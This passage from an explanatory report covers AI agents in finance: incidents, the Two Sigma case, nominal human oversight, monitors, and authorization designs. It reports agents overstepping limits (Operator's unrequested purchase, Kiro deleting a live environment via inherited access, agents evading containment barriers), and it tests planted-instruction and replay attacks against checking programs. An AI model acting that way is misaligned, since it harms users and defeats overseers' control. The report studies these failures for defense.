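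A separate, much larger category of 261 incidents covers systems that went too far within a single task. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Operator failed to follow its mandate, and the user noticed. The 44 cases are closer to migration because the owner did give permission, but it lasted longer or reached further than the owner intended.

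We can't infer how common the problem is from the 44 cases, because Wang and colleagues counted what journalists and campaigners had reported, and they warn against reading the numbers as rates. They also checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed a little over 200. Gradual extension probably gets into the news less often than sudden failure, so their count of it may well be too low.

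Some of the 44 cases involve access that a system inherited or kept. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, assigned a coding agent called Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro worked with the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The company had not exempted the agent from the rule. A trading agent that uses a trader's login might acquire the trader's limits in the same way.

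In another case, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because it still held copies from when they were public. Permissions that expire would help with inherited logins, but they would not remove data that a system has already stored.

### Work passed on to further agents

An agent may give part of its task to other agents. The saver's agent might use a specialist tax agent to work out which shares to sell, and the tax agent might get price histories from a third. Ferreira proposes that authority may shrink along such a chain but never grow. If the saver's agent may trade only in index funds, then no agent it recruits may trade in anything else. Software could check this at every step and count each violation as a loss of control.

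*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal paper, explains that under common law a human agent may appoint a subagent if the principal consents, or in an emergency when the agent must act to protect the principal's interests but cannot reach them. The paper suggests that courts or lawmakers could adapt this rule for AI agents, but notes that widespread delegation to further agents raises wider questions. A saver who has never heard of the tax agent can hardly have consented to its appointment, unless a line in the terms of service counts as consent.

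Ferreira's rule controls formal authority, but real authority can still build up further down the chain. Suppose the tax agent can recommend sales but cannot trade. If the saver's agent accepts every recommendation, the tax agent effectively decides what the saver sells, even though the permission log lists it as read-only. The same thing happens among people in Aghion and Tirole's company, where divisions far below the shareholders make most of the choices. The 12 kinds of failure in Wang and colleagues' study do not include this one, so the study does not measure how often it occurs.

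### Staff who can no longer do the task

Checking a proposal takes skill, and people lose skills they don't use. Holmström describes how a whole organisation can lose them. Once teams build their work around a system's output, the staff at the start of the process do less analysis of their own, and those at the end assume someone has already checked. The staff remain formally accountable but find it harder to intervene.

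The clearest measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Across 1,443 examinations that doctors carried out without the AI, they found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4% of those done before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% of those done afterwards. Since this was a comparison over time and not a controlled trial, changes in patients or workload may account for part of the fall. The doctors were experienced, though, and the change appeared within months.

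Wang and colleagues recorded 54 incidents of unhealthy dependence. Of these, 49 arose in closely supervised use, most often from emotional attachment to chatbots. The other five involved systems that acted largely alone. One was a fatal crash involving a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months. Despite repeated warnings, he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds out of 37 minutes. The crash reflects a lapse in attention more than a loss of driving skill. Both problems matter for an adviser, but a firm can restore attention by giving people more time, while lost skill takes training to recover.

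Skill loss also makes the shift of authority reinforce itself. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded boss regains control as soon as her load falls, because she can still check proposals as well as before. If checking less also makes her worse at it, each proposal takes more effort to judge, so she checks even fewer, and a lighter load may no longer fully restore her control.

### Reliance on one provider

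A firm that depends on one provider may have to delegate on that provider's terms. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) makes this argument about public bodies. Theories of delegation usually assume that whoever delegates can choose what to hand over and how, but public bodies often have to accept the constraints of a vendor's product, a standard tool or existing infrastructure. The argument is theoretical and has no figures for finance, but a small advisory firm that buys its assistant from a software company seems to be in much the same position.

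Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets a subordinate act without asking but can stop the work later at a cost. She steps in only when she stands to lose more than the cost of stopping. By the same reasoning, a firm that would need to spend $200,000 to replace its provider will put up with any change in the assistant's behaviour that costs it less than that, even one it would have refused when it signed the contract. As more of the firm's work comes to depend on the provider, the cost of leaving rises, and the firm will accept more unwanted behaviour.

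### What happened at Two Sigma

The CFA Institute's post calls the Two Sigma case a textbook example of governance drift. Records from the SEC, the American securities regulator, describe two separate failures that lasted different lengths of time.

According to the SEC's order of January 2025, Two Sigma's employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of its investment models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. The SEC also faulted the firm for not adopting and implementing reasonable policies for these models.

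The alleged changes to the models took place over about 21 months, less than half of that time. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), which announced a lawsuit that September, alleges that one developer secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly told his firm, Two Sigma, that the models were producing original forecasts when he had made them copy other models' forecasts, and earned millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. Two Sigma bought and sold securities for its clients in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, which cost some of them at least $165 million. The firm repaid the money. Prosecutors brought criminal charges on the day the SEC announced its lawsuit.

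The CFA Institute post's figure of "nearly four years" matches neither period and probably blends the two. The difference matters because the longer period involved something like drift, in which people knew a control was weak and left it that way while the models kept trading. The shorter one involved an alleged fraud in which a person deliberately hid what he was doing.

The case gives only partial support to the idea that authority passes to systems. The firm kept formal authority over the models while someone else controlled what they did, which is the separation Aghion and Tirole describe. But that person had a financial motive, and the models did what he had set them to do. The case fits the 1997 theory of subordinates with private interests better than it fits the idea that software gains power through inertia. The narrower lesson for AI agents is that a firm can trade on its clients'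 behalf for almost two years without knowing what its own systems are doing. The firm's controls would have been no better at detecting a change caused by a vendor's update, with no dishonesty involved.

### An advisory desk over 18 months

Incident reports describe how events ended, and experiments usually last an hour or less. Neither covers the months in which a firm's authority passes to the system, so this section uses an invented case.

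Suppose a small firm has three advisers and 90 clients. Its AI assistant proposes trades every Monday. An analyst recalculates each proposal using records from the custodian, the company that holds the clients' assets, and an adviser checks it against the client's file before approving it. In the first three months the assistant makes 400 proposals, and the advisers refuse or change 12 of them.

In month 4 the firm reviews those 12 and finds that only two involved trades under $10,000. It decides that trades below that amount will go ahead at 3 p.m. unless an adviser objects. The advisers save six hours a week, and nobody can identify a client who is worse off.

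In month 8 the firm also asks the assistant to plan clients' withdrawals and year-end tax sales, because it already has all the data and the advisers have disliked this work for years. Many proposals now consist of several linked trades, so an adviser can no longer refuse one trade without disrupting the others.

The analyst takes another job in month 12. The firm doesn't hire a replacement, because the assistant now attaches a check of its own figures to each proposal and the analyst had found only three errors in the past six months.

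In month 16 the provider offers to store the client files on its own platform. The firm accepts and cancels its separate feed of records from the custodian, which saves $30,000 a year. The advisers like having everything in one place.

One Monday in month 18, the assistant proposes selling $80,000 of a client's bond fund as part of a plan that also covers a withdrawal due on Wednesday. The adviser vaguely remembers the client saying she wanted to keep that fund. The trade is large enough to need approval, so the screen shows buttons to approve or refuse it.

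To judge the plan, the adviser would have to get the holdings from the custodian, which now takes a day, and work out the tax on several possible sales, which she last did more than a year ago. The client's file on the platform opens with the assistant's own summary, which doesn't mention the fund. If she refuses, the firm will need another plan by Wednesday, and nobody there can build one without the assistant, so she approves the sale.

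The refuse button works as it did on the first day, and under the firm's written policy, advisers still decide. The managers who made the four changes were deciding about working hours, tedious tasks, a vacancy and a subscription. Each could have defended their decision at the time, but none was considering who would choose the clients' trades. The fall in refusals from 3% to almost nothing would not have alerted them either, because the firm would see the same fall if the assistant had become very good.

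Losing the firm's own custodian feed mattered more than some of the other changes. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the principal can verify at once, from soft information, which she can only take as a suggestion. They show that a principal who has learned nothing herself can sometimes still use her right to refuse, by withholding approval until the subordinate produces hard evidence that rules out the worst projects. While the firm had its own feed, the adviser could have demanded such evidence from the assistant and checked it in a few minutes. After month 16, any evidence the assistant gave her would have come from the same platform as the proposal.

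## When should a person have to approve, and does approval work?

The adviser in month 18 had the right to refuse the $80,000 sale but lacked the records and time to judge it. Making her approve more trades would not have helped. For approval to work, a firm has to choose which actions a person must approve, and then check whether the approvers catch mistakes.

### Which actions need a person

The choice depends on how much damage an action could do, whether anyone can undo it, and how easily someone can check it. Sisodia combines these in a Decision Delegation Matrix:

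| | Weak independent checks | Strong independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or hard to undo | People decide, and AI mainly gathers and reshapes information | AI may recommend or prepare the action, but a person must sign it off |
| Minor or easy to undo | AI assists, and someone checks its output before use | AI may act alone within limits, with monitoring and a way to roll back |

The checks must not rely on the AI's own account. While the invented firm kept its feed from the custodian, the adviser could compare an $80,000 sale with outside records, so the assistant could properly recommend it. When the firm cancelled the feed in month 16, the same sale moved to the top left cell of the matrix, where the AI should do little more than gather information, so the managers should have cut the assistant's authority that day.

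Sisodia describes the matrix as a synthesis of existing research, not a regulatory standard, and leaves open whether such measures predict safe deployment. One weakness of the matrix is that it puts consequence and reversibility on a single axis, although they can vary independently. Nobody can cancel a completed purchase of $200 of Ford shares, but its consequences are minor. An adviser can correct a client's recorded appetite for risk in seconds, but a wrong entry can misdirect every trade until someone notices it.

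A firm could instead base approval on how much money would still be lost after the best attempt to correct a mistake. If an agent makes the saver's $6,000 switch by mistake, the saver can trade back and lose the trading costs, any tax, and any loss from price changes in between. If the agent sends $6,000 to a stranger's bank account, the saver may lose all of it. The transfer therefore needs a person's approval far more than the switch does, even though the sums are the same.

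Software can sort actions this way automatically. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that blocks every action on a forbidden list, allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The advisory firm might forbid borrowing, allow rebalancing trades under $2,000 up to a daily total, and leave everything else to the adviser. The gate holds up harmless trades if the categories are too coarse, but very fine categories require someone to maintain a long list of rules.

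The agent seems to be a poor judge of when to ask. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted 6,623 failures that users had described on Reddit. In 276 the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 81 it asked when it should have carried on. These counts don't measure how often either happens, because users are more likely to post about a deleted file than a needless question. In a separate survey, 73 experienced users thought that the kinds of failure they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. That is a reason to decide beforehand which types of action need approval, rather than rely on the user to spot trouble as it happens.

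### What people miss when they approve

An action can look harmless at approval and still break the user's instructions because of earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent later asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it.

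They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to review an agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, and saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
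| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers with the ordinary prompt approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts may also have helped, but after adjustment the estimate ranged from 19.7 points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. The researchers had also not preregistered their analysis. When a violation depended on links across several steps, volunteers with either of the two fuller screens approved 7 of 30 requests. An adviser has the same difficulty judging a $9,000 bond fund sale if the screen does not show that it is the fifth such sale this month.

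Half of the requests in this experiment were bad, far more than a firm should expect. If only 10 in 1,000 were bad and reviewers with the best screen behaved as the volunteers did, they would refuse about 8 of the bad requests and about 140 of the good ones. Roughly 19 in 20 refusals would then be mistaken. Real reviewers would probably respond by approving more readily, and so catch fewer of the bad requests.

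People also approve too much when the requests concern ordinary errands. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately let through about 40% of the overreaching ones. When an AI model reviewed the actions instead, about 46% went through.

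A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. About 60% of the overreaching actions went through under these rules, the highest share of the three groups. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions during the day, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. They saw fewer prompts than the group asked to approve every action (10.9 on average, against 18), but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing rules. A saver whose mandate consists mostly of "ask me first" rules also postpones the decisions, so their protection depends on how well they answer later.

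At Robinhood, customers give final approval of each trade only if they choose that option, so some may never be asked. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about handing over tasks in nine areas, including personal finance. Those open to some AI help described in their own words how the AI should work, and only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Most people may take that right for granted, and anyone who does can easily leave the option switched off.

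### How strong is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. For the adviser in month 18, refusing took much more effort than approving, because approving took one click and refusing meant producing a new plan by Wednesday.

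How often people follow wrong AI advice varies with who takes part. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the American public followed wrong advice on an easy identification task about 18% of the time, compared with about 8% for cadets at the West Point military academy. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a study of people diagnosing disease from tissue samples. AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led them into an error they would probably not have made without it. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, though it may have made the errors worse, and there were few cases to go on.

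A review of research on explaining AI decisions, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In those four, experts did tasks from their own field. When experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the other studies paid online workers, who had good reason to hurry, to do unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

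On this evidence, a licensed adviser who knows her clients should do better than Yan's participants or the volunteers. But a pathologist can examine the tissue sample and form a view of it before or after reading the AI's. An adviser who sees only the assistant's summary has no comparable evidence to check, so her experience protects her less than the expert studies suggest. Financial experiments do not settle the matter, because the Korean pension study by Choi and colleagues tested savers who received advice, and there seem to be no controlled trials of professionals approving an AI's trades.

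### A day with 320 requests

Suppose a reviewer receives 320 requests in a 480-minute working day. With no breaks, the reviewer has 1.5 minutes for each. If the firm sends only the riskiest 10%, the reviewer has 15 minutes for each of 32 requests and never sees the other 288.

The second arrangement is better only if the risk ranking is good enough. Suppose eight of the 320 requests are bad, and the reviewer catches 40% of bad requests when spending 1.5 minutes on each request and 80% when spending 15. Reviewing everything catches 3.2 of the eight on average. If the ranking places six of the eight among the 32, the reviewer catches 4.8 on average, but if it places only three there, the reviewer catches 2.4. With these catch rates, the second arrangement catches more bad requests only if the ranking places more than half of them among the 32.

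The firm can also set aside some time to check requests ranked as safe. If the reviewer spends 12 minutes on each of the 32 risky requests, 96 minutes remain, enough to give 12 randomly chosen requests eight minutes each. Suppose two of the 288 requests ranked as safe are bad every day. The sample has about an 8% chance of including at least one of them on a given day, and an 82% chance over 20 working days. These checks would protect few clients directly, but within a month or so the firm would probably learn that its ranking was rating some bad requests as safe.

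People who get too many approval requests tend to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports from users whose agents worked on their files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and some of these users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

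A long run of approvals is weak evidence that the assistant deserves more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. It recommends that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone, which would help reviewers decide which actions to check most carefully.

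### How to spot nominal oversight

A firm might look first at how often reviewers refuse or change a proposal. That rate depends on the quality of the proposals and on the reviewers' care, as the invented firm's falling refusals showed.

A manager can't tell from the refusal rate alone how well reviewers catch bad proposals. Suppose reviewers see 400 proposals. If 1% are bad and the reviewers catch all of them, they refuse four and no bad ones get through. If 10% are bad and they catch only one in ten, they also refuse four, but 36 bad ones go ahead.

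A firm can learn more by comparing reviewers. If it assigns proposals to two advisers at random, and over several hundred proposals one refuses 4% and the other 0.2%, the quality of the proposals is unlikely to explain the gap, though the adviser who refuses more may be too strict. Edits are also informative if the firm counts only those that change the security, amount or timing of a trade, because an adviser can reword a note to the client without thinking about the trade.

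Time per decision is useful mainly at the extremes. Nobody can check a trade against a client's file in ten seconds, so a median of ten seconds is strong evidence that the adviser isn't checking. A median of five minutes proves less, since the adviser may have left the screen open during a phone call. Comparing times across proposals also helps, because a careful reviewer should take longer over an $80,000 sale than over a routine switch, and should open the custodian's records more often.

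The most direct test is for the firm to plant proposals with deliberate errors, such as the sale of a fund that the client has asked to keep or an order with an extra zero, and count how many the reviewers catch. If a reviewer approves a planted trade, the firm's software has to cancel it before the order reaches the broker. Sisodia proposes a similar exercise in which finance students inspect AI output seeded with errors in numbers, citations and interpretation, but does not claim to have shown that it works.

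If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%. With so few trials, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the reviewer might be missing about half of the errors or only one in eight. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60–79%. A small firm could reach 100 trials by pooling five reviewers, but the result would describe the desk as a whole, not any one person.

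The catch rate makes the refusal rate easier to interpret. If reviewers refuse four proposals out of 400, all of them rightly, and catch 70% of errors, then about six proposals were bad and about two got through. Using the ends of the catch rate's interval gives a range of zero to five that got through. These estimates will be too low if the planted errors are cruder than the assistant's real mistakes, and so easier to catch, or if reviewers recognise the test and are careful only while it lasts.

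### Letting evidence set the assistant's authority

A firm that keeps such records could use them to widen or narrow the assistant's authority. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, a paper by Matthew Dixon, works out a mathematical policy for doing this with portfolio decisions. Instead of approving or refusing a recommendation, the firm blends it with one from a reference process that it has already validated:

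executed decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the AI's authority. If the AI recommends that the saver hold 40% in shares, the reference process gives 60%, and α is 0.25, the firm puts 55% in shares.

To choose α, the firm needs a belief about the hidden state of the market. It updates this belief with Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. Suppose the market is either calm or stressed, and that yesterday the firm thought calm was 90% likely. From experience, a calm market stays calm the next day 95% of the time, and a stressed one turns calm 20% of the time. Before looking at today's evidence, the firm should therefore put the probability of calm at 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 87.5%. The AI reads the news and puts it at only 30%. The firm multiplies the two probabilities for each state (0.875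 × 0.3 for calm and 0.125 × 0.7 for stressed) and rescales the results to add up to one. Its new belief is 75% calm and 25% stressed.

The policy then measures how risky it would be to act on that belief, using a quantity called Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H is the uncertainty of the belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. D measures how sharply the belief has moved since the last period, and C is the firm's expected loss given the belief. Suppose the firm expects to lose 2% in a calm market and 20% in a stressed one. In the example, H is 0.81, D is 0.09 and C is 0.065, so the result is about 0.058. If the belief had stayed at yesterday's 90%, the result would have been about 0.018.

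The policy chooses α, the weight given to the AI's recommendation, from a short list, so there is no fixed threshold at which the AI gains or loses authority. It picks the weight with the best expected result over time, after subtracting penalties for financial risk, departure from the reference process, human intervention, and α multiplied by Belief-at-Risk. With a penalty rate of 2, raising α from 0.25 to 0.5 adds a penalty equal to about 0.9 percentage points of return when Belief-at-Risk is 0.018, and about 2.9 points when it is 0.058. The expected return from following the AI's recommendation must be that much higher for the policy to choose the larger weight. People set the penalty rates beforehand, so a cautious firm can use them to make the policy cautious.

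Dixon tested the policy on 500 simulated histories for each of four kinds of AI. When the AI became unreliable, following all its recommendations lost 2.5% a year on average, while the policy earned 5.6% and the reference process alone earned 5.3%. With an excellent AI, following all its recommendations earned 8.9%, the policy 6.1% and the reference process 4.7%. Like insurance, the policy protected against an unreliable AI, but it reduced the return from an excellent one by 2.8 percentage points a year.

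The policy also beat five simpler rules in three of four conditions, and lost narrowly to one of them when the AI was persistently poor. However, the score used in this comparison rewards much the same things the policy is designed to maximise. On the Sharpe ratio alone, the policy's average rank was no better than that of a rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

The results from replaying historical market data are harder to reconcile with the policy's purpose. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the policy raised its authority from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the Sharpe ratio of the blended portfolio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. He says the replay tests how the policy allocates authority and is not meant to identify a profitable strategy. Even so, a firm would want to know why results got worse when the AI had better evidence and more authority.

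A firm would have to solve some further problems before it could use the policy. Dixon proves that a change in the AI's stated confidence alone leaves its authority unchanged, but the AI's probabilities for the market still feed into the firm's belief. If the AI in the example had wrongly put calm at 99%, Belief-at-Risk would have fallen almost to zero, and giving the AI more authority would have seemed to add almost no risk. The AI's track record is meant to guard against this, but investment results accumulate slowly. If the AI beat the reference process by two percentage points a year, and the gap typically varied by five points from year to year, the firm would need about 25 years for the average gap to reach two standard errors.

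Blending suits portfolio weights better than yes-or-no actions, such as sending a payment to a new account. It also needs a reference process, which the invented advisory desk no longer had by month 18. Dixon's tests used simulations and stored AI outputs, so the policy has not yet been tested on a live system.

### Before the action, afterwards, or by another AI

Approval before an action can prevent a loss, so it is worth requiring for large payments and other steps that nobody can undo. It works less well as a routine check on everything, because people's attention is limited. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* adds that reviewing only overall patterns is no substitute, because it is too coarse to stop harms that show up late. The paper proposes that the principal write down rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, let it work, and then inspect the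 logs and revise the rules. People would approve only the actions that meet a condition they had set. The argument is philosophical, and nobody has yet tested it on a trading desk.

Reviewing a sample of trades afterwards works well when trades are small and frequent. The reviewer has no deadline, can ask for outside records, and can look at a month of sales to the same client together. A random sample also catches kinds of error the risk ranking was not built to find. But the trades have already gone through, so the firm has to be ready to compensate clients and to check the accounts it did not sample for the same mistake.

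Another AI system can check every action, but the results so far depend heavily on how it works. The model that reviewed actions in Yan's experiment did no better than people. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps its own record of what the agent has done and traces where each file came from, without relying on the agent's description. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of attempts in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

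Adding a person can weaken a check like that. Out of 1,000 forbidden actions, a monitor with this detection rate would flag 892 and miss 108. If reviewers then approved 24.2% of the flagged actions, as the volunteers did with the best screen, another 216 would go through. The total could reach 324, compared with 108 if the monitor blocked everything it flagged. The detection and approval rates come from different tests, so the total is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a firm should let such a monitor block by default and use reviewers only when someone asks for a release.

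A second AI adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the people or the system it is checking. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of errors and a monitor misses 11%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about 3% of errors get past both. If the reviewers also miss every error that the monitor misses, 11% get past both. Shared mistakes are more likely when everyone works from the same source, so the advisory firm would gain little from a monitor that read the client files on the provider's platform. The firm would first need to restore the custodian feed.

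## What keeps the limits outside the system's own control?

A monitor that blocks forbidden trades protects a client only if the agent cannot switch it off, rewrite its rules or reach the broker by another route. Writing "never place an order above $10,000" in the agent's instructions does not provide this protection, because the model that reads the rule also determines whether the agent follows it. During 2026, AI agents at more than one company exceeded the scope their operators had authorised, sometimes by getting around the barriers meant to contain them. The main remedy is to have the AI model propose each action and a separate program, which the model cannot alter, decide whether to authorise it.

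Computer security used this idea long before AI agents. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every request to use a protected resource. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and simple enough for people to examine thoroughly. A short list of trading rules can meet the last condition, but a language model can't, because nobody can establish what it will refuse by reading through its billions of parameters.

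An ordinary login establishes that a program may use an account, but not whether it may sell this fund, in this amount, today.

### One order, from proposal to record

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) turns the principle into a design for financial firms. "Inference" is the model's reasoning, and "authority" is the power to make a transaction happen. The saver's $6,000 switch from shares to bonds illustrates the design, starting with the sale of the share fund.

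The agent cannot send that sale to the broker. Instead it fills in a form with fixed fields, which Gong and colleagues call a financial action intent. The fields identify the saver, the agent, the mandate and the person who answers for it, and they specify the fund to sell, the amount ($6,000) and the broker. The agent also attaches its data sources and its reasons. The reasons may help someone investigate a mistake later, but they don't affect whether the order goes through, however persuasive they are.

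The checking program then compares the form with its own records. It verifies that the firm has registered this agent for this purpose, that the mandate is still in force and covers the fund, that the amount is within the limit, that the agent used the current version of the policy, and that a person has approved the sale if the policy requires it. The program contains no AI model, so the same form and records always produce the same answer. It also returns a code giving the reason for its answer. If it cannot confirm a fact it needs, it refuses the order or passes it to a person.

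If every check succeeds, the program issues a token, a digital permission with a signature the agent cannot forge. The token covers only this sale and contains an expiry time, a single-use number, and a fingerprint of the order, meaning a short code computed from the order's contents that changes if anyone alters even one digit.

Separate software connects to the broker, and it carries out the sale only if all of these hold:

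- the signature is genuine;
- the fingerprint matches the order it has received;
- the token has not expired;
- nobody has used the token's number before.

If someone hijacks the agent after the check and changes $6,000 to $60,000, the fingerprint no longer matches and the order fails. Sending the original order a second time also fails, because the software marks the number as used in the same step that accepts the sale.

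Finally, the system stores the form, the rules that passed or failed, the reason code and the broker's reply, so that another program can rerun the decision. It does not mark the sale as complete until the cash has arrived and the accounts match.

The design blocks every order while the checking program is down. Gong and colleagues therefore want firms to decide before an outage who may trade by hand, with whose approval, and how those trades will be recorded. Otherwise staff are likely to improvise a way around the check, and they may keep using that workaround after the outage.

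### How the design did against 36 attacks

Gong and colleagues built a prototype and wrote 48 test cases, 12 each in company treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Thirty-six were attacks, eight were legitimate requests, and four involved a supplier that took payment but did not deliver. They ran every case against three arrangements. In the first, the agent had direct access to the software that executes transactions. In the second, the software running the agent checked each request itself. The third was the full design, with a separate check and tokens.

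| Attacks | Accepted with direct access | Accepted with checks in the agent's own software | Accepted with a separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive amount, forbidden asset, expired mandate, missing approval | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Outdated policy, planted instruction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Recipient or payment route changed after the check | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Same permission used twice | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
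| **All** | **36 of 36** | **20 of 36** | **0 of 36** |

All three arrangements let the eight legitimate requests through. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the zero in the last column was predictable, because the program must refuse any mismatched order. The column for the agent's own software is more informative. Its checks stopped an oversized order as reliably as the separate program did, but 12 of the 20 attacks that beat them worked by changing or repeating a transaction after it had passed the checks. A firm that tests its agent only with oversized orders could therefore conclude that the built-in checks are good enough.

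The test used no live AI model, so it doesn't estimate how often a real agent would attempt such things. It also didn't include attacks on the checking program or theft of the key that signs the tokens. It included only eight legitimate requests, too few to show how often the design would obstruct ordinary business.

### What a trading mandate contains

The checking program is only as good as the mandate it enforces. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, offers a vocabulary for writing mandates that software can read, called the Trading Governance Profile. Shajari is an independent researcher who has applied for patents on aspects of governing and authorising agents. The paper includes a sample mandate for a portfolio-management agent:

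| Part of the mandate | Sample |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Analyse shares, recommend trades, construct a portfolio; propose, place and cancel orders |
| Forbidden actions | Withdraw cash, change the risk policy, alter login credentials |
| Assets | Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple |
| Order size | Up to $30,000, with a person's approval above $20,000 |
| Holdings | Up to 25% in one position; gross exposure up to 1.0 |
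| Daily loss | Up to 3% |
| Independence | May execute orders alone within the limits |
| Passing work on | Only to execution agents, and only one step down |

A gross exposure limit of 1.0 normally means that the combined size of all positions can't exceed the value of the account. The software blocks any consequential action that the mandate doesn't list, so a new ability doesn't come with permission to use it. In one of Shajari's tests, an agent tried to trade a complex derivative that the mandate didn't mention, and the software blocked the request before it reached the broker.

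The sample leaves out an end date and a limit on the number of orders. A real mandate should have both, and the profile allows for them.

### When the evidence no longer fits

A mandate can become unsafe even if its wording stays the same. A firm may have allowed an agent to trade alone because it did well in tests during a calm market. If the market then becomes volatile, the test results are still genuine, but they no longer reflect current conditions. Shajari therefore distinguishes between whether evidence is valid, meaning authentic and unexpired, and whether it is applicable, meaning that present conditions match those in which it was collected. Evidence must be both to justify the agent's authority.

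In this approach, the principal's mandate sets an upper limit on the agent's authority. Within that limit, software calculates how much authority the current evidence supports, which Shajari calls effective authority. The sample mandate requires support for nine claims before the agent may trade real money on its own, including that the model and strategy are sound, the data are reliable, the risk controls and the broker connection work, and nobody has corrupted the agent's instructions. One piece of evidence supports the claims about the model and the strategy, and it applies only if the firm still uses the model version it tested, market conditions are no worse than "elevated", and the market data are at most 30 seconds old.

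When something changes, the software looks up which evidence depended on it, which claims that evidence supported, and what the firm's policy requires when those claims lose support. In the main test, the market moved from a normal state to one in which nobody had evaluated the agent. The policy had allowed the agent to place live orders of up to $10,000 without approval, well under the $30,000 ceiling. After the change, it could only propose practice orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. The agent regained its earlier authority when the market returned to normal.

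Replacing the model has a similar effect, because the old test results describe a different model. An agent's own learning might too, because the firm cannot assume that earlier results still apply after the agent rewrites its memory or acquires a new trading skill. The agent can be restricted to practice trading if its data is stale, or to making proposals if there are signs that outside text is steering it. A trading halt immediately removes its right to place orders, without any reassessment of evidence.

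How far an agent's authority shrinks depends on the policy as well as the evidence. Shajari applied a cautious policy and a more tolerant one to the same facts. The cautious policy cut orders to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the tolerant one let the agent keep trading on its own, with live orders of up to $5,000.

An agent's limits can also change between an order's approval and its execution. Suppose the software approves a $9,000 order, but the cap falls to $1,000 while the order waits in a queue. Shajari gives the agent's authority a version number, which goes up by one whenever that authority changes. Each approved order carries the number that was current at approval. If the queued order carries number 41 and the current number is 42, the software refuses it, and the agent has to apply again under the new cap. Changes that don't affect the agent's authority don't change the number,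 so earlier approvals remained valid when Shajari changed a dashboard's colour theme.

### How far to trust those results

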